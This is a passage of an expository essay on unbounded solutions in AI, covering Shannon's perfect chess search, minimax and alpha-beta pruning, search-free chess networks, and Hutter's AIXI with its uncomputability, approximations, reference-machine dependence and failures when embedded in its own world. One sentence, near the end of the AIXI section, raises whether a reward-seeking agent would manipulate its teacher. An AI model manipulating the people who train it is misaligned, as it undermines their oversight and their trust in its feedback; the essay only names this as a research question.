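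The same questions arise for an agent that ignores a small danger to itself. Suppose a machine can work slowly and earn 1 unit per step, or work fast and earn 1.01 units with a one-in-a-million chance at each step of destroying itself. In a model that leaves out the danger, working fast is always better. Over a job of 1,000 steps, the machine does earn almost 1 per cent more on average by working fast. Over a million steps, it earns about 638,000 units on average by working fast and a million by working slowly. Slow work becomes better at about 20,000 steps. The model passes Laymon's test for a job of fixed length, because its answer becomes correct as the danger shrinks, but for any fixed danger, however small, the answer is wrong once the job is long enough.

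## Perfect chess: a solution that needs impossible computing power

In April 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay in the Southern Literary Messenger about the Turk, a life-sized figure that seemed to play chess by clockwork. Wolfgang von Kempelen had built it, and Johann Nepomuk Mälzel was showing it to audiences in Virginia. Poe correctly concluded that a person inside it was choosing the moves, but he also argued, wrongly, that no machine could play chess.

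Poe's main argument, which History of Information reprints, compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In a calculation, each step follows from the one before, so gears can carry it out. But "No one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", Poe wrote, and the opponent's free choices would interrupt any fixed course of play. A machine can play without fixing the whole game in advance, however, if it has a rule that gives a reply to every position. The opponent's move is then new data, like another number entered into a calculator.

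Poe also pointed out that the Turk sometimes lost. He thought a pure machine "would always win" because its builder could extend whatever principle won one game until it won them all. Two years after his work on noisy channels, Claude Shannon called this step a non sequitur in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), since Poe had assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally. Poe was partly right, because the same principle can produce both weak and perfect play, but perfect play needs far more computation than any machine could do.

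### Searching to the end of the game

Shannon described how a machine could play chess perfectly. It considers every legal move, every reply to each of those, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line must end, because fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. Working backwards from the ends, the machine can classify any position as won for White, won for Black or drawn with best play.

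A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10¹²⁰. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one line of play per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. He also considered a dictionary with the right move for every position. It would need only about 10⁴³ entries, because many different games pass through the same positions, but that is still far too many.

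Perfect search is an *unbounded solution*, a procedure that solves a problem only if given physically impossible computing power. It works backwards using a rule called *minimax*. We score a win for White as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The value of any earlier position is the highest value among the positions White can move to if it is White's turn, or the lowest among those Black can move to if it is Black's.

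Suppose White can play A or B, Black has two replies to each, and White then makes one last move that ends the game:

| White's move | Black's reply | Results White can then reach | True value | Material count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | Win or draw | +1 | +3 |
| A | A2 | Loss only | −1 | +1 |
| B | B1 | Draw or loss | 0 | 0 |
| B | B2 | Win or draw | +1 | +5 |

If White plays A, Black will choose A2 and White will lose. If White plays B, Black will choose B1 and White can draw. So A is worth −1, B is worth 0, and White should play B.

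Now suppose the machine has time to look only as far as Black's reply. It reaches four unfinished positions and needs an *evaluation function*, a formula that estimates how good an unfinished position is. The last column uses the simplest one, the value of White's pieces minus the value of Black's, with a pawn counting as 1. The worst score that can follow A is +1 and the worst that can follow B is 0, so the machine plays A. It then loses, because Black can reply with A2, which leaves White a pawn ahead but in a hopeless position.

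Shannon's example of an evaluation function gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It subtracted half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. He called the last two figures rough estimates. He also warned against applying such a formula in the middle of an exchange, when White may be a queen ahead only because Black has not yet recaptured.

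### Forty-seven years to Deep Blue

Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations. At one evaluation per microsecond, each move would take more than 16 minutes, and Shannon expected the resulting play to be weak. He proposed looking further ahead after checks, captures and other forceful moves, and ignoring pointless ones. In an experiment by Adriaan de Groot, a chess master had chosen a move after considering only 44 positions.

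In 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper, IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, about 200 times the speed Shannon had called very optimistic. But the extra speed alone adds little depth to the search. In three minutes, plain minimax looks between five and six single moves ahead at Shannon's speed and about seven at Deep Blue's.

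*Alpha-beta pruning* made a larger difference. Suppose a program has found that B in the table is worth 0, and then finds that A2 loses. It can reject A without examining A1, because Black would answer A with A2 or something at least as bad for White. Pruning always gives the same answer as full minimax, and if the program examines the best moves first, it can look about twice as far ahead in the same time. At Deep Blue's speed this raises the seven moves to about fourteen. For the whole game it reduces 10¹²⁰ to about 10⁶⁰, which is still too many to search.

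### The argument for unbounded analysis

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, draw a general lesson from this history. Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* grants that someone with an unbounded solution to chess might still be 47 years from a practical one, but it argues that people who cannot state a program that would solve a problem in principle are confused about what kind of work the problem requires. In the resulting method, which supporters call *unbounded analysis*, researchers first look for a solution that assumes unlimited computing power and try to make it practical later. AIXI is an unbounded solution for an agent that has to learn how its environment works.

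The argument is that an unbounded solution removes confusion and leads towards a bounded one, which real computers can run. Arbital supports the method by pointing out that a problem nobody can solve with infinite computing power certainly can't be solved with less. That is true, because any program that runs on a laptop would also run on an unlimited computer. But this point is about which solutions exist, and people may still find the practical solution before the unbounded one.

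One example is Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. To follow the rule Shannon gives for perfect play, a player writes the pile sizes in binary, one above the other, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against best play. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the rows are 011, 100 and 101, and only the middle column has an odd count. Taking two matches from the pile of 3 makes every count even. At the New York World's Fair in 1940, Westinghouse exhibited a machine that played Nim perfectly without searching a game tree.

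### Whether the perfect solution removes confusion

Poe's case supports the first claim. He thought that choosing a move required a mind, but minimax shows that it requires only a list of legal moves and a way to compare results. Anyone who understands minimax can see what is wrong with Poe's argument, even if nobody ever runs the procedure.

Minimax can also be used to prove facts about chess without any search. Shannon considered a version of the game in which players may pass. If White has no winning first move, White can pass. Black then faces the same position in mirror image, so Black has no winning move either. White can therefore always get at least a draw. The proof depends on the idea of a position's true value, which the unbounded solution makes exact.

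Supporters also use the method to expose empty definitions. A programmer might say that the ideal machine plays the move with the greatest "goodness" and assign goodness a Greek letter. Even unlimited computing power could not run this program, because nobody has specified what it should calculate. Minimax passes the test because it specifies the calculation.

However, it removes only one kind of confusion. Three of the hardest parts of practical chess are judging an unfinished position, deciding which moves deserve attention and learning from past games. The perfect player needs none of them, because it examines every line of play to the end of the game. Shannon discusses these problems only when he turns to limited machines. He called the failure to learn from mistakes his machine's chief weakness. He suggested that a second program might adjust the evaluation function according to results,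 but thought the available methods were not very practical.

Defenders of unbounded analysis acknowledge that a solution can be too easy because it omits the confusing part of the problem. They respond by stating what is missing and requiring a new solution that includes it. This works unless the missing part is the limit on computing power, as it is in chess. A researcher who restores that limit is no longer doing unbounded analysis.

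### Whether it leads to a practical one

Deep Blue's search was a shortened form of perfect search, and pruning was a discovery about minimax. For positions with seven pieces or fewer, programmers have worked backwards from every possible ending and stored the exact results. The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* gives the April 2026 Elo ratings of the two best-known as 3652 for Stockfish, which uses minimax with pruning, and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, which uses a different kind of search. Elo ratings measure strength from results, and a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76 per cent.

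Minimax guarantees the right move only if the search reaches the end of the game, so it gives no such guarantee for the shortened searches that practical chess programs use. Around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau found artificial games in which searching deeper, without reaching the end, makes the choice of move worse. Deeper search usually helps in chess, but people learned this by building programs. How well a shortened search plays also depends heavily on the evaluation function, which minimax does not supply.

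A further objection is that people may get a strong player by training a network on data, without a theory of how to play. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned without examples of human play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains the method. A neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A tree search uses these estimates to decide which moves to explore, and may reveal that a promising move has a strong reply. Training then brings the network's move estimates closer to the search's results, and its predictions of who will win closer to the results of finished games. The improved network guides the next search.

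The objection is right that nobody had to write an evaluation function for AlphaZero, but its designers supplied the rules of chess and the idea of looking ahead.

### Networks that play without search

A harder test is whether a network can play well without searching during the game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built such a network with 270 million parameters. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. On the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, but only 2299 against other programs.

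The network's training targets all came from search. The researchers took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each position for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would take one machine about 24 years. In a tournament among the programs, the network was rated 412 Elo points below Stockfish, which corresponds to an expected score of about 8 per cent against it.

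Later networks have mostly kept to this pattern. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes one that learned from Stockfish 17. According to Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), the strongest network without search that year was one from the Leela project, which learned to match the move preferences of an AlphaZero-style tree search. They also say that every earlier network in this line of work learned by imitating a stronger but slower teacher.

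Miłosz and colleagues then trained Leela's network further by having it play itself without tree search. The best version gained about 17 points, which raised its expected score against the original from 50 to about 52 per cent. The true gain may be slightly smaller, since they picked the best of many versions. Further training mostly promoted moves that the original network had ranked second or third. Neither of the two versions they analysed learned to play the right move in any of the 390 puzzle positions where the original had given it a probability below 5 per cent. The network's learning without search thus depended heavily on what it had already learned from search.

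The objectors' best evidence may be GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a much weaker player that Ruoss and colleagues also tested. This general language model learned from text, without needing to be given a theory of chess, and reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess. But records of human games contain the results of players thinking ahead, so even this model may have learned from search indirectly.

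Playing without search also leads to errors, which become more common as the calculation gets longer. Miłosz and colleagues report that Leela's network solves 99.9 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles, but 77 per cent of mates in four and 58 per cent of mates in five. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a missed mate in one, where the network gave the mating move a probability of 29 per cent and another move 36 per cent. They traced the error to features inside the network that gave too much weight to defence.

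These networks may also do something like search internally. Earlier researchers found signs that one of Leela's networks represents future moves while choosing the present one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that such a network often finds the winning move in its middle layers, but the last layer replaces it with a safer one. "Without search" therefore means only that no program outside the network explores the tree during play.

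### What the game tree is still good for

Defenders of unbounded analysis can reply that the game tree still defines what all these systems approximate. Stockfish estimates the true value of each position, and the networks imitate those estimates. The definition also helps in testing, because a mate in five is a fact about the game tree. Researchers can therefore say that a network got 42 per cent of such puzzles wrong, not just that it disagreed with another program.

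This reply is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument. It gives researchers a reason to define a perfect answer before they judge approximations to it, but doesn't show that they will find the approximations by starting from that definition. Chess was also an easy case, as Shannon noted, because its rules already define the legal moves and the goal exactly.

The standard of perfect play is also hard to apply to a whole game. Nobody knows the result of perfect play from the opening position in chess, or how many points Stockfish would lose to a perfect player, whereas an engineer can calculate the capacity of a noisy channel and see how far a code falls short of it.

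The standard also doesn't show which mistakes matter most to an imperfect player. A perfect player would excel at both puzzles and whole games, but Miłosz and colleagues found that training on puzzle solutions alone raised the network's puzzle score from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent and lowered its playing strength by 258 points. Ruoss and colleagues had a similar problem with won positions, because their training data scored every forced mate as a 100 per cent chance of winning. Their network sometimes switched between different ways to win and risked not winning at all. They therefore let Stockfish choose among the best moves once the game was nearly won. A perfect player doesn't need this help, because it can take the slowest win without making a mistake.

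The perfect move can even be the wrong one for a limited player. Suppose a sacrifice wins by force, but only if White finds ten exact moves in a row. A player who finds each of them 90 per cent of the time will complete the win in only 35 per cent of games, and might score better with a quiet move that leads to a theoretical draw. Some theories of rationality deal with cases like this by defining a rational choice in a way that accounts for the computation it requires.

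## AIXI: a definition of the best possible agent

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is an agent that starts without knowing the rules of its environment, unlike a perfect chess player, who knows the rules before the game starts. It has to work out how the environment behaves from the percepts it receives, while collecting as much reward as it can. Hutter's definition combines Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction with a search through possible futures, much like the search in perfect chess.

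### A mixture of every computable environment

In each cycle, AIXI sends an action to its environment, and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The observation might be a camera image. The reward is a number, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 the rest of the time.

A computable environment amounts to a program that takes a list of actions and produces a list of percepts. Hutter defined AIXI using a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any such program. The particular machine chosen is called the *reference machine*. Each program is a string of bits, and AIXI gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. In Solomonoff's *mixture* of all the programs, the probability of a series of percepts, given the actions, is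 the total weight of the programs that would produce it.

The weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Shane Legg and Hutter defend the principle in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with a question from intelligence tests. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but its next value is 58. Both rules fit the numbers given, so people choose the shorter one.

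When a percept arrives, AIXI discards every program that would have produced a different one. The remaining programs keep their weights, so each has a larger share of the total. AIXI does no other learning. It can still handle randomness, because a random environment is equivalent to a mixture of programs that each fix the outcomes in advance.

### Two environments that reward opposite actions

Suppose there are only two programs. The first is 2 bits long and has a weight of 1/4. It gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The second is 3 bits long, has a weight of 1/8 and gives the opposite rewards.

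If AIXI has one action to take, left scores 1/4 and right scores 1/8, so it goes left. Dividing these scores by the total weight of 3/8 gives expected rewards of 2/3 and 1/3. Now suppose AIXI goes left, receives a reward of 0, and has one more action to take. The first program would have given a reward of 1, so AIXI discards it. Left now scores 0 and right scores 1/8, so AIXI goes right.

An agent that knows from the start that it has two actions can plan for what it will learn from the first. Either action will show which program is running, so AIXI can count on choosing correctly the second time:

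| First action | Total reward under the first program | Total reward under the second program | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 1 | 5/8 |
| Right | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

AIXI again goes left. The calculation picks the best action wherever AIXI has a choice and averages over the environment's possible responses. This procedure, called *expectimax*, differs from minimax in chess because it does not treat the environment as an opponent.

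### The full equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. Split into two for easier reading, it is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · w

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. k is the present cycle, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. U is the reference machine, q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The second line adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, produce exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The percepts before cycle k have already happened, so the sum excludes any program that contradicts them.

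In the first line, the square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. Each Σ adds up the results for every percept the environment might send, and each max picks the action with the highest result. The arg max at the front returns the best action rather than its score. For the two-program case with k = 1 and m = 2, the expression after the arg max equals 5/8 for left and 1/2 for right, as in the table.

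### Five idealisations

AIXI's definition relies on five idealisations. The first is unlimited computation, since AIXI considers infinitely many programs and every possible future of each. The second is a dualistic boundary between agent and environment. The program q receives AIXI's actions but has no access to whatever computes them, which is a problem when the agent is part of its own world.

The third assumption is that the environment supplies the reward. For a robot, Hutter suggests combining its battery level, the condition of its body and marks from a teacher, but the equation would work with any number. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removes this assumption by giving the agent a *utility function*, which scores whole histories, so the environment has to send only observations. Somebody still has to choose this function. A best policy exists if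 it is continuous, which means roughly that the distant future makes little difference to the score.

Fourth, AIXI assumes that its environment is computable. *Universal Intelligence* defends this assumption by arguing that there is no evidence that the physical universe is impossible to simulate on a computer. The assumption allows for random processes, because a computer can calculate the probabilities of coin tosses even though it cannot calculate the results.

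The fifth idealisation is the choice of reference machine. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, so the machine determines what counts as simple. The definition does not specify which machine to use.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

No computer could finish AIXI's calculation, however long it ran, whereas a computer searching the whole game tree of chess would eventually finish. One reason is that some programs run for ever without producing the next percept, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. A program that has produced no output for a billion steps might be about to produce a percept that matches the history, or it might never produce anything.

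Some uncomputable quantities are *limit computable*, which means that a program can estimate them ever more closely, although we can't tell from its output how close it is. One example is the total weight of the programs that produce a given string. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its running total rises towards the true value.

Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit computable in 2012. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that this is wrong for the standard version with an unlimited future, at least on some reference machines. One difficulty is that two actions may be exactly equally good. Either would do, but the estimates of their values may keep changing places, and no finite calculation can confirm the tie. The other is that the standard definition of long-run value counts only futures in which percepts never stop arriving.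 (For the version with a fixed lifetime, in the equation above, their bounds leave the question open.)

They fixed both problems by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, and by defining long-run value one step at a time. The resulting agent is limit computable. They argued that any ideal of a perfect agent should also be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. This standard is still weak, because someone who stops the calculation early gets an answer but no estimate of its error, whereas an engineer who uses the ideal gas law can look up the error.

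### AIXItl and MC-AIXI-CTW

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. It first searches for proofs that particular programs never overestimate the reward they will earn. In each cycle it then runs the programs with such proofs and follows the one with the highest estimate. The time per cycle grows roughly as t·2^l, and with l = 100 there are about 10³⁰ programs to consider. Hutter acknowledged that AIXItl is still intractable. It also depends on the reference machine, and Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a choice of weights that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

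*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presents MC-AIXI-CTW, a runnable program that approximates AIXI. It replaces the full search with a sample of possible futures. In a game on a four-by-four grid, looking 12 steps ahead would mean examining about 69 billion sequences of actions and percepts, but the program sampled 500 per move. It also replaces the set of all programs with *context trees*, simple models that predict the next bit from up to 96 recent ones, and gives more weight to smaller trees.

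The researchers tested the program on nine small games without telling it the rules, so it had to learn how to play by trial and error. In one game, Tiger, a pot of gold is behind one door and a tiger is behind the other. Finding the gold earns 10 points and meeting the tiger loses 100. The player can also listen, which loses 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. Opening the door reported to be free of the tiger loses 6.5 points on average after one report, but gains 6.7 after two reports that agree.

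It reached optimal or nearly optimal play in eight of the games, including these four:

| Game | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze, a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 |
| Kuhn poker, with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 |

The ninth was a version of Pacman in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. Nobody knows the best possible score, so we cannot tell from the result how close the program came to it.

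These were good results for 2009, and the program matched or beat two rival learning methods on every game where they could be compared. However, it needed help that AIXI's equation does not include. Its search looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few to show the long-term benefits of exploring, so the researchers made it take random actions during training, almost all the time at first. The experiment therefore supports the general approach of combining weighted models with search, but it doesn't show that AIXI itself would explore enough. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers brute-force approximations of AIXI more interesting in theory than in practice, because steady gains require very rapidly growing amounts of computing.

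### What the proofs establish

AIXI's best guarantee is about prediction. Veness and colleagues reproduce Hutter's proof of it for environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate. The guarantee limits the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities for each percept and the true ones. Their expected total over all cycles, even in an unlimited future, is at most K ln 2, where K is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program for it on the reference machine. For an environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the expected total is at most about 693, so the expected average over a million cycles is below 0.0007 per cycle.

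The guarantee covers only the percepts that follow the actions AIXI takes, not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

*Universal Intelligence* also introduced a score for agents, the *Legg-Hutter measure*. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight. A simple program that records which actions have paid off in which situations would score higher. AIXI has the highest score of all, because it maximises expected reward using the same weights. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since K is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore looked for a practical test that estimates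 it.

Critics have questioned the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) accepts that shorter programs are better explanations of an agent's percepts. But in the measure, the programs are the environments that test the agent, and longer ones tend to be harder, so they should arguably count for more. Hibbard also notes that with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

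Legg and Hutter also claimed that AIXI eventually performs as well as possible in every environment where a general agent can, but later results contradict this. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that, for any margin below 1/4, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, eventually stays within that margin of the best achievable value in every computable environment. The 2026 paper's own agent occasionally takes a random action, so this result does not apply to it, and it meets a slightly looser standard.

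### When the reference machine is a bad one

On a different reference machine, the first program in the left-right example might be 3 bits long and the second 2 bits. The weights are then 1/8 and 1/4, so AIXI goes right first. The choice of machine does little harm here, because AIXI loses one reward if its first guess is wrong and then uses the percept to correct it. In pure prediction, too, changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. Legg and Hutter knew that their measure depended on the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

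Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no such limit exists for an agent that chooses its own actions. Suppose that AIXI can either wait, for a reward of 0.1 per cycle, or press a button. Under one program, with a weight of 1/32, every press gives a reward of 1. Under another, with a weight of 1/2, the first press reduces that reward and all later ones to 0. The expected reward from pressing is then 1/17 per cycle, or about 0.06, so AIXI waits. Both programs predict 0.1 for waiting, so waiting gives AIXI no evidence about which one is true, and it faces the same choice in the next cycle. It will therefore wait for the rest of its life, even if the first program is true and pressing would have given ten times the reward.

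If we swap these weights, pressing earns 16/17 on average, and AIXI presses at once. With the original weights, AIXI correctly predicts every percept it receives, but it never presses the button, so it never discovers that it was wrong about it.

The general theorem is that, for any computable policy and any positive ε, some reference machine makes AIXI follow the policy for as long as AIXI expects it to yield a reward greater than ε. Leike and Hutter call the resulting weights a *dogmatic prior*, because AIXI sticks to an arbitrary doctrine to avoid a bad outcome. The doctrine could be a method that predicts only one bit in three correctly, in which case AIXI would do worse than a coin toss. An AIXI built on such a machine can score close to the minimum on the Legg-Hutter measure. Changing the machine used for scoring instead can give a policy of doing nothing a score close to the maximum.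 Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior*, under which an AIXI with a fixed lifetime has no reason to prefer any action to any other.

Allowing only natural machines might exclude dogmatic ones, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One proposal is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with only a short translation. But a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, and the reverse translation can also be fairly short if the doctrine is simple. The proposal also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

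Leike and Hutter also showed that another of AIXI's optimality results does not distinguish it from other policies. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but he and Leike proved that every policy has it. If another policy differs from a given one, there is a point where the two choose differently, and some computable environment pays 1 forever after the given policy's choice and 0 forever after the other's. The other policy does worse in that environment, so it cannot be at least as good in every environment.

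The underlying problem is too little exploration, which also affects other agents that learn by weighing hypotheses in this way. One remedy is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists it among the additions that alleviate the problem. Another remedy is Lattimore's BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But BayesExp has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard of vanishing shortfall after falling into an inescapable trap, by doing as well as possible inside it.

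### Whether AIXI is an unattainable bound

AIXI resembles the Carnot and Shannon limits in that agents that computers can run can come as close to its score as we like. A table of AIXI's actions for every possible history of the first k cycles is finite. If k is large enough, later rewards add almost nothing to the score, so an agent that follows the table scores almost as well as AIXI. As with Shannon's random codes, the proof shows that a good table exists but gives no practical way to find it.

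The bound is also much weaker than Carnot's because it applies to an average over environments and changes with the weights. Hibbard had shown this in 2008 with a construction that needs only a finite table. For any environment, one can design a reference machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment and every other program starts with a long row of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have almost none. This environment can contain a table of what the original AIXI might do in its first n cycles, and give a reward of 0 for those actions and 1 for the actions of some other agent. If most of the reward comes in the first n cycles, the other agent scores almost 1/2 and the original AIXI almost 0. This does not contradict the theorem, since the new machine defines a new AIXI, which has the highest score on that machine.

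Giving all environments equal weight would not solve the problem. Hibbard considered environments with a finite number of states, none of which ever recurs, and gave equal weight to all those of the same size. He proved that every agent then gets the same score, because the past contains no information about the future. A useful measure therefore has to give some environments more weight than others. He proposed writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, which would make them more like the physical world.

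For each reference machine, AIXI thus sets an upper bound on the average score, but no single AIXI bounds all agents in the way that Carnot's formula bounds all heat engines between two temperatures. Carnot's limit also rests on a law of physics, which an engine that beat the limit would refute. AIXI's bound holds because AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises the average score, so no experiment could show another agent beating it.

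### Bennett's objection

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) argues that the dependence on a reference machine results from a larger mistake. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it. How well a program performs therefore depends on its interpreter as well, so a claim about the intelligence of the program alone is subjective. Bennett calls the mistake *computational dualism*, after Descartes's view that the mind is a separate substance that acts on the body.

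He is right that a program's behaviour depends on what runs it, but Leike and Hutter's result concerns AIXI's reference machine, which sets the weights of its hypotheses and is not the hardware that runs the agent. Agents with the same weights would choose the same actions on different makes of computer, and one computer could run two agents with different weights. The result is evidence that intelligence scores depend on prior assumptions, which would be true even if the hardware made no difference.

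Bennett's alternative treats the agent as part of the environment and replaces simplicity with *weakness*. Among the policies that fit the examples so far, it selects the one that permits the most outputs. He proves that this choice is the most likely to generalise, and presents it as an objective upper limit on intelligence. But the proof assumes a finite vocabulary of statements that the system can realise, and that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett argues that unequal odds would imply that the environment favoured some goals over others. Equal odds may be reasonable, but they are still an assumption about which tasks an agent will meet, so his limit also depends on a prior choice.

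### What AIXI's defenders use it for

Most defenders present AIXI as a theoretical ideal rather than a plan for a machine. Hutter calls it a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm. He favours starting with a general principle and deriving approximations from it, as chess programmers did with minimax. Veness and colleagues call AIXI an "optimality notion", which defines the best behaviour when limits on computing are ignored and can guide the design of practical programs. Their own program is the best evidence that it can guide design, although it also shows how much designers have to add. Hutter also sees AIXI as a way to make vague questions precise enough to study mathematically, such as whether an agent that only wants reward would manipulate its teacher.

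*Universal Intelligence* also defends the measure against the complaint that nobody can calculate it, by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random infinite sequence, roughly, as one that no program can compress much. They cannot check a sequence for every possible pattern, so in practice they run a set of statistical tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to keep the strong definition and improve the tests.

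This is a good answer to the complaint about calculation, but the comparison with randomness fails when the reference machine changes. Changing the machine changes the complexity of every sequence by at most a fixed amount, so the same infinite sequences count as random on all machines. But a change of machine can move an agent that does nothing from near the bottom of the ranking of agents to near the top. Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI may still serve as a "gold standard" for AI, but only as a relative theory, in which "the most intelligent agent" has no meaning until somebody specifies the machine.

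## What goes wrong when AIXI is placed inside its own world

AIXI's theorems describe an agent that affects the world only through its actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe they are being simulated by the game.

Critics say AIXI would fail in four ways if it ran on a real computer. It would not recognise its hardware as itself, would ignore side channels such as heat, could not represent the possibility that others might predict it, and could not learn about a world containing another AIXI. The cause of each failure matters because AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, keeps the dualistic boundary between agent and environment, so it would not fix failures caused by that boundary.

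### Hardware that AIXI does not treat as itself

AIXI can learn a lot about its own hardware. If its robot has a camera and stands in front of a mirror, a program that simulates the room, the robot and the light entering the camera will predict AIXI's percepts well. But every program in AIXI's mixture receives the actions as input. Even if a program simulates the robot's computer in full detail, it moves the simulated robot according to that input rather than using the simulated computer to work out what the robot will do next.

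AIXI can still represent losing its influence on the world. A program that models its environment can ignore all actions after an anvil crushes the robot, and send only a blank image and a reward of 0 from then on. But AIXI cannot represent the possibility that it will choose badly later, because its equation assumes that it will take the best action at every future step.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives an example suggested by Samuel Alexander. A robot cleans up after a nuclear accident, and in some rooms radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

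Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 per visit for staying outside, 10 for cleaning a room, and −20 for pressing the wrong switch inside. If radiation makes it press the wrong switch half the time, entering gives −5 on average. AIXI correctly learns what cleaning and the switch do, but it plans to clean, so it values entering at 10 and goes in. After a thousand visits its total reward is about −5,000, when it could have earned 1,000 outside, even though it never mispredicted what would follow an action.

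The dualistic boundary causes this failure, and AIXItl has it too, because the proofs it relies on concern rewards under AIXI's own mixture. But the failure also depends on what the robot records as its action. If it records the action AIXI intended, then "clean" leads to a loss of 20 half the time in the history. AIXI can learn this like any other fact about the room, and it stays out. Wyeth and Hutter have a version of AIXI that works similarly by recalculating at every step what it would have chosen in the past.

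### Death as missing probability

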